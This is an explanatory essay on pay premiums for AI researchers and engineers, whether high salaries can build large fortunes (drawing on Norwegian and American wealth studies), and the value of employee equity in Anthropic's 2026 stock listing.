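*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked academic papers to confidential US Census Bureau pay records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. It counts someone as an AI researcher if the field they have published in most is AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision or data science. "Industry" means every employer except universities and colleges, so it includes hospitals. The figures are earnings from a person's main job, in 2015 dollars.

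| Yearly pay, 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in industry, 99th percentile | $595,000 | $1,940,000 | +226% |
| AI researchers in industry, 90th percentile | $236,000 | $517,000 | +119% |
| AI researchers in academia, 99th percentile | $301,000 | $392,000 | +30% |
| AI researchers in academia, 90th percentile | $184,000 | $186,000 | +1% |
| Scientists of all fields in industry, 99th percentile | $835,000 | $1,254,000 | +50% |
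| Scientists of all fields in industry, 90th percentile | $272,000 | $415,000 | +53% |

The $1.94 million in the first row, which the study labels "top 1% earnings", is the pay at which the top 1% begins, equal to about $2.2 million in 2021 prices. The data contain about 22,500 AI researchers in industry around 2020, so roughly 225 of them earned more than this. The true number is probably higher, because the study could match only 63% of the author entries on papers to a person in the pay records.

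In 2001, an AI researcher at the 99th percentile in industry earned 29% less than a scientist at the same percentile across all fields. In 2021, an AI researcher at that percentile earned 55% more. At the 90th percentile, AI researchers went from earning 13% less to earning 25% more. The steep rise began in the early 2010s, around the time that AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and technology companies began to invest heavily in neural networks.

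Average pay is far lower. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research in industry earned an average of $158,000, 20% more than men in industry across all scientific fields. Women earned $113,000, 28% more than women across those fields. In the decade before, the differences were only 3% and 16%. The study's averages are geometric means, which give less weight to very high earners, so they are a reasonable guide to typical pay and the typical premium. For example, if nine people earn $150,000 and one earns $1.94 million, the ordinary average is $329,000 and the geometric mean is $194,000.

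In academia, the average AI researcher's pay fell 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021. Akcigit and colleagues think the fall probably reflects a growing number of doctoral students and adjunct teachers in the field, not a pay cut of that size for professors. The records leave out academics' consulting fees, so the study somewhat overstates the pay gap between academia and industry.

### What the pay records leave out

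The records cover only wages, so they omit unexercised options and any gain on shares after vesting. They also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared and four years before Meta's largest reported offers. Top pay today is therefore probably well above $1.94 million.

But not all of that $1.94 million is strictly pay for work, because it includes any rise in share prices between grant and vesting. The share prices of the large American technology companies rose several-fold in the 2010s, so some of the growth in top researchers' pay must have come from the stock market. The study can't separate these gains from pay for work. An engineer who joined a company with a flat share price would have earned much less for the same work.

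The highest pay goes mostly to men. Women held 23% of AI research jobs in industry around 2020 but made up only 12% of the top tenth of earners, up from 11% two decades earlier. At the 90th percentile, women in industry earned 20% less than men in the 2000s and 28% less in the 2010s, although the same gap narrowed slightly across all sciences. The median age of top earners in AI fell from 44 to 41, which gives them a few more years to invest what they earn. People born in China or India held 29% of AI research jobs in industry in the 2010s, up from 23%, and US-born researchers earned less than several of the foreign-born groups.

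### Moving from a university to a company

Comparing pay in industry and academia in the same year mixes the effect of the employer with differences between the people who work there. To separate them, Akcigit and colleagues followed AI researchers who changed jobs between 2004 and 2018. They compared people who left academia with people of the same age and field who moved between academic employers in the same year. Relative to that group's pay, the leavers' pay had risen by 34% in the year of the move and by 63% three years after it. Among scientists of all fields, leaving academia brought a relative gain of 23% over the same period.

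This is the best available estimate of what an employer adds to pay, because a person's talent is the same before and after the move. But two years before they moved, the leavers earned only about $57,000 a year, compared with about $90,000 for those who moved within academia, so a relative gain of 63% does little more than close that gap. Many of the leavers were probably doctoral students or postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), so part of the gain may be the ordinary rise from a trainee's pay to a full salary.

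People in other fields also move to industry, and comparing AI researchers with them gives a more plausible estimate of the premium for AI in particular. The relative gain from leaving was about 32% larger for AI researchers than for scientists overall. However, people who leave probably had unusually good offers, and those who stay might not get the same. The study also includes only leavers who remained in industry for four years, which excludes anyone who soon regretted the move and went back.

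Some of the higher pay may compensate researchers for publishing less, since those who care about publishing will want more money to do less of it. Three years after the move, AI researchers who left academia were publishing about 65% fewer papers than those who moved within it.

Most of the recent growth in moves from academia to industry has been to large, older companies. The share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left each year for a company with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017. The share who went to younger or smaller companies didn't change. Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may come from how the study classifies companies. If the company is listed, any shares these researchers receive are almost equivalent to cash.

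### Premiums in job advertisements

The best-known high estimate comes from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. Its *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) puts the average premium for AI skills at 62%, based on more than one billion job advertisements from 27 countries and territories. The premium ranges from 16% in government and the public sector to 118% in consumer markets.

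PwC doesn't explain how it calculates this figure. The methodology appendix to its *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026) describes how the firm measures jobs' exposure to AI, changes in skills, and productivity, but not the wage premium. According to ICTbusiness, which carried the 2025 results, PwC compares jobs that require AI skills with similar roles that don't. The size of the premium depends heavily on how similar those roles are. If the comparison group for a machine-learning engineer includes customer-support staff at the same company, most of the premium is the difference in pay between engineering and customer support.

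The figure also changes too fast to plausibly measure the price of skill. PwC's 2025 edition reported 56%, up from 25% a year earlier. That would require pay in AI jobs to have risen about 25% relative to pay in similar jobs in one year. In Britain, the premium rose from 11% in 2024 to 34.2%. PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026) describes this as wages tripling in a year, but the premium tripled, while wages in AI jobs rose by about 21% relative to others. Swings of this size more likely reflect changes in which employers are advertising and which of them state a salary. PwC also advises companies on adopting AI, so a high figure may help its business.

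Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026), in *Pay and Beyond*, are much more open about their method. They took a random sample of ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025 and classed a job as AI work if the advertisement asked for at least one of 279 AI skills. They then compared advertised salaries for AI work and other work in the same industry and state, at the same time, with the same requirements for education and experience. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the premium fluctuated, at roughly 15–20% in companies of every size. It then rose steadily to almost 30% by the end of 2025, while the share of advertisements asking for AI skills went from about 1% to almost 3.5%. (The study's other wage equations use the logarithm of salary. If this one does too, a coefficient of almost 0.3 means a premium of nearly 35%.)

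The controls listed for this estimate do not include occupation. A bank might ask for a bachelor's degree and three years of experience when hiring either a machine-learning engineer or an accountant. Any difference between the two salaries then counts as an AI premium, even if the machine-learning engineer earns no more than the bank's other engineers. Closer comparisons tend to give smaller premiums. Castaneda and colleagues cite Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues (2025), who found a premium of about 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills in the United Kingdom.

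Selection of this kind may also explain why the premium rose most, to nearly 30%, at small and medium-sized companies. As Castaneda and colleagues acknowledge, an AI job may differ more from the typical job at a small company than at a large one. For example, the premium for a data scientist would be much larger at a dental practice than at a software company full of engineers.

Advertised pay also differs from actual pay. Only about 36% of the advertisements state a salary, and a stated salary normally leaves out shares, which make up much of the pay at large technology companies and frontier labs. The advertised premium could therefore overstate what an ordinary engineer gains and understate what a star gains. Advertisements for AI jobs mention remote work and parental leave more often than other advertisements do, so AI workers don't seem to be giving up good conditions for higher salaries.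 Remote work can be worth as much as the premium. Cullen and colleagues (2025), cited in *Pay and Beyond*, found that American technology workers would on average accept 25% less pay for a job they could do at least partly from home.

### The same job at the same grade

On Levels.fyi, a website where technology employees report their pay, AI engineers at one grade earned 34% more than other engineers at that grade in late 2024 and 29% more in mid-2026. The premium in job advertisements was rising during this time.

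Both trends can happen at once. More employers outside technology have started asking for AI skills, and they advertise those jobs at salaries well above what they usually pay. At technology companies, more engineers have learned to work on AI, which makes the skill less scarce.

AlgeriaTech's *The AI Premium Is Real* reports much smaller premiums, using other Levels.fyi figures for the third quarter of 2025. Entry-level AI engineers earned about 6% more than their peers, down from 11% in 2024. At staff level, a senior grade, the premium was 19%, up from 16%. Premiums based on Levels.fyi data can thus be 6%, 19% or 29%, depending on the grade and presumably on who counts as an AI engineer. The data also comes from employees who choose to report their pay, and they may not be typical.

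Ravio, a company that sells pay data to employers, measures the premium for AI jobs separately from the premium for working at an AI company. AI engineers earn 5–16% more than software engineers at the same level, though the difference almost disappears among managers. Companies whose main product is AI pay 9.7% more than other companies for the same role, level and country. If the two effects multiply, an AI engineer at an AI company earns 15–27% more than a software engineer elsewhere, which is close to the 29% from Levels.fyi. Between a third and two thirds of this combined premium comes from the employer. Accountants and recruiters at AI companies also receive the 9.7% premium, so it can't be a reward for knowing how to train a model.

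Pay differences between individual employers are much larger. According to AlgeriaTech, which again relies on Levels.fyi, the median American software engineer received total compensation of about $190,000 in 2025. The median was $215,000 at Microsoft, $288,000 at Google and $555,000 at OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers are probably more experienced than average and passed a more selective hiring process, so an ordinary engineer hired there would not necessarily earn $555,000. Still, Google's median is 34% higher than Microsoft's, a larger difference than most estimates of the premium for AI work.

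Pay is also becoming less equal among AI engineers. In the Levels.fyi data, the ratio of 90th-percentile pay to median pay rose from 2.06 to 2.23. At a constant median of $300,000, that would raise 90th-percentile pay from $618,000 to $669,000. This fits with the falling premium at entry level and the rising one at staff level. The average premium is therefore a less accurate predictor of a particular AI engineer's pay than it used to be.

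### What a published paper or a line on a CV is worth

Pay data can't show how much an individual qualification is worth, because people who have it may differ in other ways from those who don't. Two studies deal with this problem better, but they measure job prospects rather than pay.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used records from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores even for rejected papers. Among about 18,000 researchers who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, they compared those whose paper was accepted with those whose paper was rejected. To make the comparison fair, they gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in age, education, career so far, and paper scores.

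Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5–6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. For established academics it was about 2 points.

Some of this effect is a reward for luck. Editors' decisions on papers with middling scores are hard to predict. In 2014 another leading conference, NeurIPS, had some papers reviewed twice, and Miserocchi and colleagues report that the second review rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. If a job at one of the six companies pays $100,000 a year more than the alternative, acceptance is worth an average of $9,400 a year to a student or postdoc. A few gain the full $100,000 and most gain nothing, so two equally able people can be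 paid very differently because they had different referees. The accepted papers still had slightly higher average scores after the weighting, so luck doesn't explain the whole effect.

Among students and postdocs, acceptance had a lasting effect on moves to big technology companies only for men. For women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track job, which can lead to a permanent university post, by about 7 percentage points one to two years after the conference. The estimates for women are uncertain because the sample included only 728 women. But academic jobs usually pay less, so the estimates fit the Census evidence that women's share of the best-paid AI jobs has hardly changed.

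In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) asked 1,725 people with recruitment experience, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States, which candidate they would invite to an interview from pairs of invented CVs. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. Over 22,195 choices, AI skills raised the chance of an invitation by 8–15 percentage points. Selection can't explain this result, because the researchers decided at random which CVs mentioned AI skills. The effect was weakest for graphic designers, whose recruiters worried more about AI's effect on creative work. Recruiters who often used AI themselves favoured candidates with AI skills more strongly.

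The candidates were fictional, so the experiment tests the value of claiming AI skills, not of having them. Certificates from universities or technology companies generally added little to a candidate's own statement that she could use AI, although a university certificate did help office assistants without a degree. Such a statement is easy to add to a CV, and as more applicants add one, recruiters will learn less from it and the advantage should shrink. Recruiters had to choose one candidate from each pair, so every invitation one candidate gained through AI skills was lost by the other. The research, which was funded by a Microsoft institute, is good evidence that AI skills help an individual get ahead of other applicants, but it doesn't show that workers as a group would gain if everybody had them.

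### What the premium adds to savings

The table applies four of these premiums to the median software engineer's $190,000. It assumes that she pays 40% tax on the extra money, saves the rest, and earns 5% a year after inflation for 30 years. The last column compares the result with the $43.2 million that the neighbour with $10 million would have by then if he reinvested everything.

| Premium | Extra pay per year | Extra savings per year | Value after 30 years | Share of the neighbour's wealth |
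|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (entry level, Levels.fyi) | $11,400 | $6,800 | $0.5 million | 1% |
| 19% (staff level, Levels.fyi) | $36,100 | $21,700 | $1.4 million | 3% |
| 30% (US advertisements) | $57,000 | $34,200 | $2.3 million | 5% |
| 62% (PwC) | $117,800 | $70,700 | $4.7 million | 11% |

A premium of 19% could pay for a much more comfortable retirement, or bring an engineer level with people who own about a million dollars, but it makes almost no difference to the gap with the neighbour. She would need to save a constant amount of more than $500,000 a year to catch up with him, and even PwC's premium would provide only a seventh of that.

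Getting a job at a better-paying employer raises pay far more than reaching staff level does. Median pay at OpenAI is $365,000 a year higher than the median engineer's pay, a gap ten times the staff-level premium. After 45% tax, that extra pay would add about $200,000 a year to her savings and bring her to 31% of the neighbour's wealth after 30 years. Few engineers can get such a job, and much of the pay may come in shares whose value could fall.

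Premiums also exclude any increase in pay that AI workers share with other engineers. Fortune (2026) reports, from Levels.fyi data, that the median base salary offered to software engineers at venture-backed start-ups reached $200,000 as these companies competed for AI talent. That is $40,000, or 25%, more than in 2022. The increase is about as large as the staff-level premium, though inflation accounts for a good part of it.

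Even an AI researcher at the 90th percentile of industry pay would not catch up with the neighbour. Pay at that level was about $590,000 in 2021 prices, or roughly $350,000 after 40% tax. A researcher who lived on $150,000 could save $200,000 a year, but to catch up she would need to save more than $300,000 in the first year, even if her savings grew by 2% annually. At the 99th percentile, a researcher on $2.2 million would keep about $1.2 million after 45% tax. She could save $1 million a year and pass the neighbour in the fifteenth year if her pay stayed at that level throughout. The Census study gives pay at each percentile for each year but doesn't report how many of the people at the top in one year are still there fifteen years later.

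## Where large fortunes come from

If high pay often led to great wealth, many of the richest households would have built their fortunes by saving their wages. Checking this requires records of the same households' pay, gifts, investments and debts over decades. Norway has such records, but the United States has none for the very rich. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* (Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Norwegian records to follow the country's adult population from 1993 to 2019.

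One study compared the richest 0.1% of households aged 45–64 with households in the middle of the wealth distribution, and attributed 36% of the difference in wealth to higher saving rates, 31% to inheritances and gifts, 28% to higher returns and only 5% to higher labour income. This is good evidence that people rarely build very large fortunes from wages alone. However, the 5% figure understates the contribution of pay, and the higher saving rates have little to do with thrift.

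### How to divide up a fortune

A household's wealth at the end of a year is what it had the year before plus what it saved:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ × (RₜWₜ₋₁ + Lₜ + Hₜ)

Here L is labour income after tax, H is inheritances and gifts, R is the return on wealth, and S is the fraction of all this income that the household doesn't spend. Hubmer and colleagues have figures for every term, though they estimated some of them for certain years. They can therefore calculate how rich the top group would have been if one term had equalled its average for the middle half of households of the same age.

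At ages 50–54, the top 0.1% owned 124 times the average wealth of all Norwegian households, or about $54 million. With ordinary labour income they would still have had about 115 times the average. With ordinary returns they would have had 31 times, and with an ordinary saving rate about 9 times.

These effects add up to far more than the whole fortune because each advantage magnifies the others. Suppose an heir starts with $10 million and multiplies it by five, while an ordinary person starts with $1 million and doubles it. The gap is $48 million. Removing the heir's larger start first closes $45 million of the gap, and removing his faster growth closes the other $3 million. In the opposite order, growth accounts for $30 million and the start for $18 million. Averaging the two orders gives $31.5 million for the start and $16.5 million for growth. Hubmer and colleagues do the same with five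 factors, averaging over all 120 possible orders.

"Saving" in this calculation mostly means leaving profits in a business. The study counts profits that stay in a firm as income its owner has saved, and income from shares and businesses made up nearly 90% of the top group's lifetime resources. Over the 26 years to their early fifties, these households saved around 80% of their income. An owner whose firm earns $4 million a year after tax can save at that rate and still spend $800,000. To save at the same rate, an engineer who takes home $210,000 after tax would have to live on $42,000.

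High saving is also partly a result of being rich already. Households that began the period in the top 0.1% saved up to 80% of their income, while those that began in the bottom three quarters saved 25–30%.

The 5% for labour income understates the full effect of pay, because the calculation changes a household's pay but not its saving rate. Someone whose pay fell would normally save a smaller share of it. Hubmer and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such responses. Even so, wages could have directly paid for only a small part of these fortunes. The top group's labour income averaged about $260,000 a year after tax. Even if they had saved all of it for 26 years, it would have come to less than $7 million, an eighth of what they owned.

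### Fortunes that started from nothing

The averages combine people with very different histories. Hubmer and colleagues ranked the top 0.1% by their starting wealth plus the value of everything they later inherited. They call the highest quarter Old Money and the lowest quarter New Money. In their twenties, the Old Money group had 26 times the average wealth, while the New Money group on average owed more than they owned. By ages 50–54, the New Money group averaged about $36 million in wealth.

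| Part of the wealth gap due to | Whole top 0.1% | New Money | Old Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher saving rates | 39% | 50% | 31% |
| Inheritances and gifts | 33% | −1% | 42% |
| Higher returns | 25% | 38% | 26% |
| Higher labour income | 3% | 13% | 1% |

Labour income explains more of the gap for the New Money: 13%, or nearly $5 million, including the growth of what they saved from their wages. That leaves more than $30 million that labour income does not explain. The share was 16% in an earlier version of the paper (Ozkan, Hubmer and colleagues, 2023), which used data ending in 2015.

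The New Money got ahead by owning businesses rather than through unusually good jobs, since their labour income was about the same as the Old Money's. Equity was under 10% of their assets at the start, and by their fifties private businesses made up 95%. Their equity returned 18% a year, compared with 8.5% for the Old Money. Only 10% had a degree in law or medicine, and 38% had no more than a high-school education. Three quarters had parents outside the richest tenth, so people from ordinary families could get rich this way.

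An engineer who leaves her job to start a company shouldn't expect 18%, because that figure comes from people who ended up in the top 0.1% and so leaves out everyone whose business failed or stayed small. The median in Fagereng and colleagues' data was 0.5%.

If she stays in her job and her savings earn 5% a year, she needs to save $710,000 a year for 26 years to reach the New Money's $36 million. If her savings earn 12.2%, the New Money's average return on all their wealth, she needs to save $234,000 a year.

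### Why another Norwegian study puts labour income first

In *Where Does Wealth Come From?*, Black, Devereux and colleagues (2020) appear to reach the opposite conclusion using the same country's records. For people aged 26–46 in 1994, they added wealth in that year to all income received up to 2013. The total, which they call potential wealth, is roughly what each person could have had by spending nothing. Labour income was its most important source for everyone except the top 1%, for whom capital income and gains on financial assets became important. Black and colleagues (2023) report the same pattern in the published article.

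The two results are compatible, partly because they describe different people. The top 0.1% are a small part of the top 1%, and Black and colleagues also find that capital matters for the top 1%. Hubmer and colleagues find that the bottom 90% of households get 80–90% of their lifetime resources from work.

The studies also measure different things. Suppose two households each earn $3 million over a career and receive nothing else. One spends $2.7 million and has $300,000 left, while the other spends $2 million and has $1 million left. Black and colleagues would find that both got all their money from work, but the $700,000 difference between them is due entirely to saving.

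The studies disagree about inheritance. Black and colleagues find that it is unimportant even at the top. Their related paper, *The (Un)Importance of Inheritance* (2022), calculates that removing all gifts and inheritances would hardly change how unequally people receive money. Hubmer and colleagues attribute about a third of the top gap to inheritance. They think one reason for the difference is that the official register undervalued what people inherited, which they correct for. Until 2009, for example, it recorded many private firms at 70% below their assessed value.

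Compounding is another reason. If a 20-year-old receives a $2 million gift and it grows at 9% a year, she has $26.5 million at 50. Adding up the money she received counts inheritance as 8% of the total and capital income as the rest, even though she would have none of it without the gift. Black and colleagues also use a measure that adds later returns to each source, so compounding can't explain the whole disagreement. Gifts received before 1994 may explain some of the rest, since Black and colleagues count them as wealth that people already had.

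Hubmer and colleagues' approach is more useful for comparing a worker with an heir, because the worker never had the $2 million to invest. They also treat everything people own at 20 as a gift, which seems reasonable because the wages the Old Money had earned by age 24 totaled less than 5% of their wealth at that age.

### Business profits that depend on the owner's work

Some income that looks like a return on capital is pay for work. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2019) linked 11 million US "pass-through" businesses to their owners for 2001–2014. These are private firms whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits. In 2014, more than 84% of the top 0.1% of earners had income from one. A typical firm owned by someone in this group has about 100 employees and $20 million in sales, and might be a car dealer, a drinks distributor or a large law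 firm. Most of these owners have only one firm and say they take an active part in running it.

If the profit came from the firm's buildings, equipment and brand, it should continue after the owner leaves. Smith and colleagues found 765 firms in which an owner under 65 with an income above $1 million had died, and compared them with similar firms that hadn't lost an owner. Four years later, yearly profit per worker had fallen by about $20,600, or 54%, relative to the comparison firms, which were making $38,400. The owners who died had held an average of 66% of their firms, so the researchers scale the loss up to 82% for a firm that loses all its owners. The same method gives 83% for 5,312 firms whose owners appeared to have retired. Averaging over several income groups gives 77%, which they round to three quarters.

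The scaling assumes that owners contribute in proportion to their stakes, which is doubtful. It produces a 140% fall in profits for retiring owners who held half of the firm or less. But the adjustment is small for majority owners, and their falls are 76% after a death and 72% after a retirement, so three quarters still looks about right. The disruption from a sudden death might also damage a firm, but retirements are usually planned, and the deaths of owners aged 75 or more had no clear effect on profits.

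Smith and colleagues conclude that about three quarters of these profits are a return to human capital, which they define broadly enough to include the owner's connections and ability to extract money from others. If that part is counted as labour income, 67% of people with incomes above $1 million get most of their income from work, compared with 35% if only wages are counted.

This affects how to read the Norwegian figures, because Hubmer and colleagues count dividends and retained profits as returns on capital. If the New Money's high returns are partly pay for running their firms, work contributed more than 13% of their wealth. Counting all of the contribution from higher returns as work would raise work's share to about 51% for the New Money and 28% for the top 0.1% as a whole. That would overstate it, since a large firm with a lot of equipment presumably depends less on its owner than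 a law practice does. But work could well account for a quarter or more of New Money fortunes.

Even so, if a business owner's skill brings in another $1 million, she keeps her share of it as profit, whereas a salaried employee with the same skill gets only what her employer has to pay to keep her from leaving.

The owner can't sell her own skill. If her firm earns $1 million a year and $750,000 of that would disappear when she left, a buyer will pay only for the remaining $250,000 of annual earnings. Much of her high income makes her wealthy only if she saves it, and in that respect she is more like a well-paid engineer than like the neighbour with $10 million.

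The American study also leaves out most technology fortunes. Start-ups financed by venture capital usually can't take the legal forms it covers, and it excludes listed companies. It does include computer consultancies. In 2014 they were the ninth-largest source of profit from firms owned by people with incomes above $1 million, at $4.8 billion, while law firms were the largest, at $28.6 billion. An engineer without equity could start a computer consultancy, but she would probably lose most of the profit if she stopped working.

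### American top earners

The evidence that most favours high pay as a source of large fortunes comes from *Accounting for Wealth Concentration in the United States* (Kaymak, Leung and Poschke, 2026), which uses the Federal Reserve's surveys of family finances from 2001 to 2019. Work supplied 56% of the income of the wealthiest 1% of households, or 45% if income includes capital gains from asset sales. If those households owed their wealth mainly to inheritance or high returns, one would expect most of their income to come from capital.

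To estimate how much high pay contributes, Kaymak and colleagues built a model of people who work, save, inherit and die, and fitted it to American data. In the model, fewer than 1% of people at any time are extraordinary earners, who are 19 or 160 times as productive as the average worker. Cutting their productivity to the highest ordinary level lowers the top 1%'s share of wealth from 35% to 20%. Kaymak and colleagues also remove the causes in different orders and average the results, as in the Norwegian study. On average, top earnings account for 45% of the top 1%'s share and 43% of the top 0.1%'s. Unequal inheritances account for 19% and 23%, and unequal returns for 17% and 29%.

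This result holds when Kaymak and colleagues remove business owners from the data and refit the model. Top earnings then explain 48% of the top 1%'s share of wealth and 52% of the top 0.1%'s. This is the best evidence that very high salaries can make people wealthy without a business of their own.

This estimate is much higher than Norway's 5% partly because the two calculations treat saving differently. In the American model, people who lose their high pay also save less, so the extra saving of high earners counts as an effect of their earnings. The Norwegian calculation counts it under saving rates. This extra saving can be large, because very high pay often doesn't last and people save for the years after it ends. Only 62% of Americans in the top 1% of earners are still there five years later.

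Pay is also more unequal in the United States than in Norway, so fewer Norwegians have the chance to build a fortune from wages. Black and colleagues give Gini coefficients for income of about 0.4 for the United States and 0.26 for Norway.

The American estimate of 45% depends on a model, because nobody has followed the richest Americans' finances over their lives. A model can match today's distribution of wealth and still be wrong about how people got there. Hubmer and colleagues show this with a model of extraordinary earners fitted to Norway. It reproduced the top 0.1%'s share of wealth, but labour income accounted for 57% of their advantage in the model, compared with 3% in the records. This doesn't prove the American model wrong, because the countries differ so much, but the American estimate is much less certain than one based on actual life histories would be.

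The American result also concerns people who earn far more than most engineers. The top 1% of earners average 17 times the mean. If the average household earns $90,000, that is about $1.5 million a year, four times the pay of the engineer on $350,000. Technology companies normally pay such amounts largely in shares, so an engineer without equity is unlikely to earn that much.

### How far a salary without shares can go

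Somewhat below the very top, wealth looks much more like something an employee could build. The table covers Norwegian households from age 24 to ages 50–54 and counts everything they owned at 24 as inheritance, so its figure for the top 0.1% is higher than in the calculation that starts at age 20.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Average wealth | Saving rates | Inheritances and gifts | Returns | Labour income |
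|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th–95th percentile | $1.3 million | 62% | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| 95th–99th percentile | $2.1 million | 54% | 27% | 8% | 10% |
| 99th–99.9th percentile | $5.2 million | 41% | 37% | 13% | 10% |
| Top 0.1% | $54 million | 37% | 42% | 17% | 4% |

Between the 90th and 99th percentiles, higher saving and higher pay together explain about two thirds of the gap. Since people below the top 1% get their money mainly from work, much of that saving must come out of wages. An engineer who saves $100,000 a year and earns 5% on it has $5.1 million after 26 years. That is almost exactly the average for people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, but less than a tenth of the average for the top 0.1%.

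She could earn much more at an American technology company in Silicon Valley than in Norway, and shares can make some employees rich faster than any Norwegian wage. But the fortunes she would have to match are also larger, averaging more than $200 million for the top 0.1%. The Norwegian figure is $54 million using official valuations of private firms, which are low, and about $93 million using estimated market values.

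## What Anthropic's stock market listing did for its employees

The Norwegian and American data on large fortunes end in 2019, before AI companies' shares made many of their staff rich. The largest recent test of whether pay in shares can turn workers into owners came on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq at $83 each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and the holdings of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million per person.

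An average of $44 million is more than four times the neighbour's $10 million. But it includes shares that employees haven't earned yet, leaves out shares they already own, and is probably about four times what the typical employee has.

### Where the $232 billion comes from

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) recalculates the value of employees' equity from the final prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers of its shares. The prospectus lists 1.774 billion options and 1.027 billion restricted stock units (RSUs). Multiplying their sum by the IPO price of $83 gives $232.5 billion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an earlier version of the filing, which listed around 1.8 billion options and just over 1.1 billion other awards. At the same share price, those come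 to about $241 billion, or $235 billion once employees have paid the average exercise price of $2.91 per option.

None of the RSUs in the final count had met their service condition on the day of the listing, so employees will receive about $85 billion of the $232 billion only if they stay. Some of the options have presumably not vested either. The table shows the effect, using the same 45% tax rate as in earlier examples.

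| What the total includes, at $83 a share | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| All options and RSUs | $232.5 billion | $43.9 million |
| The same, minus the cost of exercising the options | $227.3 billion | $42.9 million |
| Options only, minus the cost of exercising them | $142.1 billion | $26.8 million |
| The same, after 45% tax | $78.2 billion | $14.7 million |

The total also leaves out ordinary shares that employees already own because they exercised options or their RSUs turned into shares. Nobody outside the company knows how many such shares there are, so the true average could be higher than $44 million.

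The seven co-founders hardly affect the average, because nearly all their wealth is in ordinary shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder's stake includes about 2.2 million options and 0.6 million RSUs. The seven founders' options and RSUs together come to $1.6 billion, less than 1% of the total.

The $44 million average divides everything among current staff, but people who leave may keep options they haven't exercised, and Cameron writes of "current and former employees" getting rich. If former staff held a tenth of the options, the average for current employees would be $2.8 million lower.

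### How many shares the company has

Cameron gives Anthropic's valuation at the end of the first day as $1.27 trillion, with a closing share price of $97.17. This can't be calculated on the same basis as the $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share, because it is lower even though the price had risen 17%.

The larger valuation uses the fully diluted share count, which includes the shares that would exist if all options were exercised, all RSUs vested and lenders converted their notes. Lichtenberg estimates this count at 16.9 billion in June, based on a statement in the filing that 846.8 million shares equalled 5% of the total. Anthropic (2026) then issued 1.10 billion new shares in the offering and sold another 0.31 billion privately to business partners, including Google and Nvidia. That makes about 18.4 billion shares, worth $1.52 trillion at $83 and $1.78 trillion at the closing price. This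 share count is consistent with the valuation of more than $2 trillion that Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports for the opening price of $111.50.

The $1.27 trillion probably came from a data service. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* displayed that market value around midday, when the price was $96, which implies 13.2 billion shares. That count would make sense if it covered only existing shares. The employees' 2.8 billion awards would explain more than half of the difference, and Amazon's convertible notes may explain much of the rest. (Google Finance also listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding, which fits neither valuation.) EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) also gives a market value of about $1.3 trillion and says the fully diluted value could be higher.

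Employees' awards should be compared with the count that includes them. On that basis they amount to about 15% of the company.

### Who has how much

The prospectus doesn't show how the awards are divided among employees, so every figure for the number of rich employees is an estimate. The most detailed estimates come from a model by Hill, a private-markets investment firm. Cameron reports Hill's estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, reports Hill's estimate that 598 people, not counting founders, hold at least $100 million. Fore's earlier article cites CNBC for "at least 400". Both figures can be right, since CNBC's is a minimum.

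Estimates of the number of millionaires vary less. *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (Free Press Journal, 2026) and *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires* (Firoz, 2026) both give 5,100, while EconoTimes counts all 5,300 employees and mentions an earlier projection of 4,250. By any of these counts, at least four in five employees have awards worth over $1 million on paper.

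Hill's model also implies that the median is only slightly above $10 million, less than a quarter of the average, since 2,800 of the 5,300 people have more than $10 million. Most of the money must therefore be near the top. If the 2,500 people with less average $5 million each, and the 2,200 between $10 million and $100 million average $30 million, the top 600 would hold about $154 billion. That is two thirds of the total, or about $257 million each.

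### Limits on selling

Employees couldn't turn most of their stock into cash right away. According to Fore, non-founders could sell up to 10% of it on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with the median $10 million in stock could therefore sell at most about $1 million at first, at the offer price, and keep $550,000 after tax, a third of the price of the median home in San Francisco.

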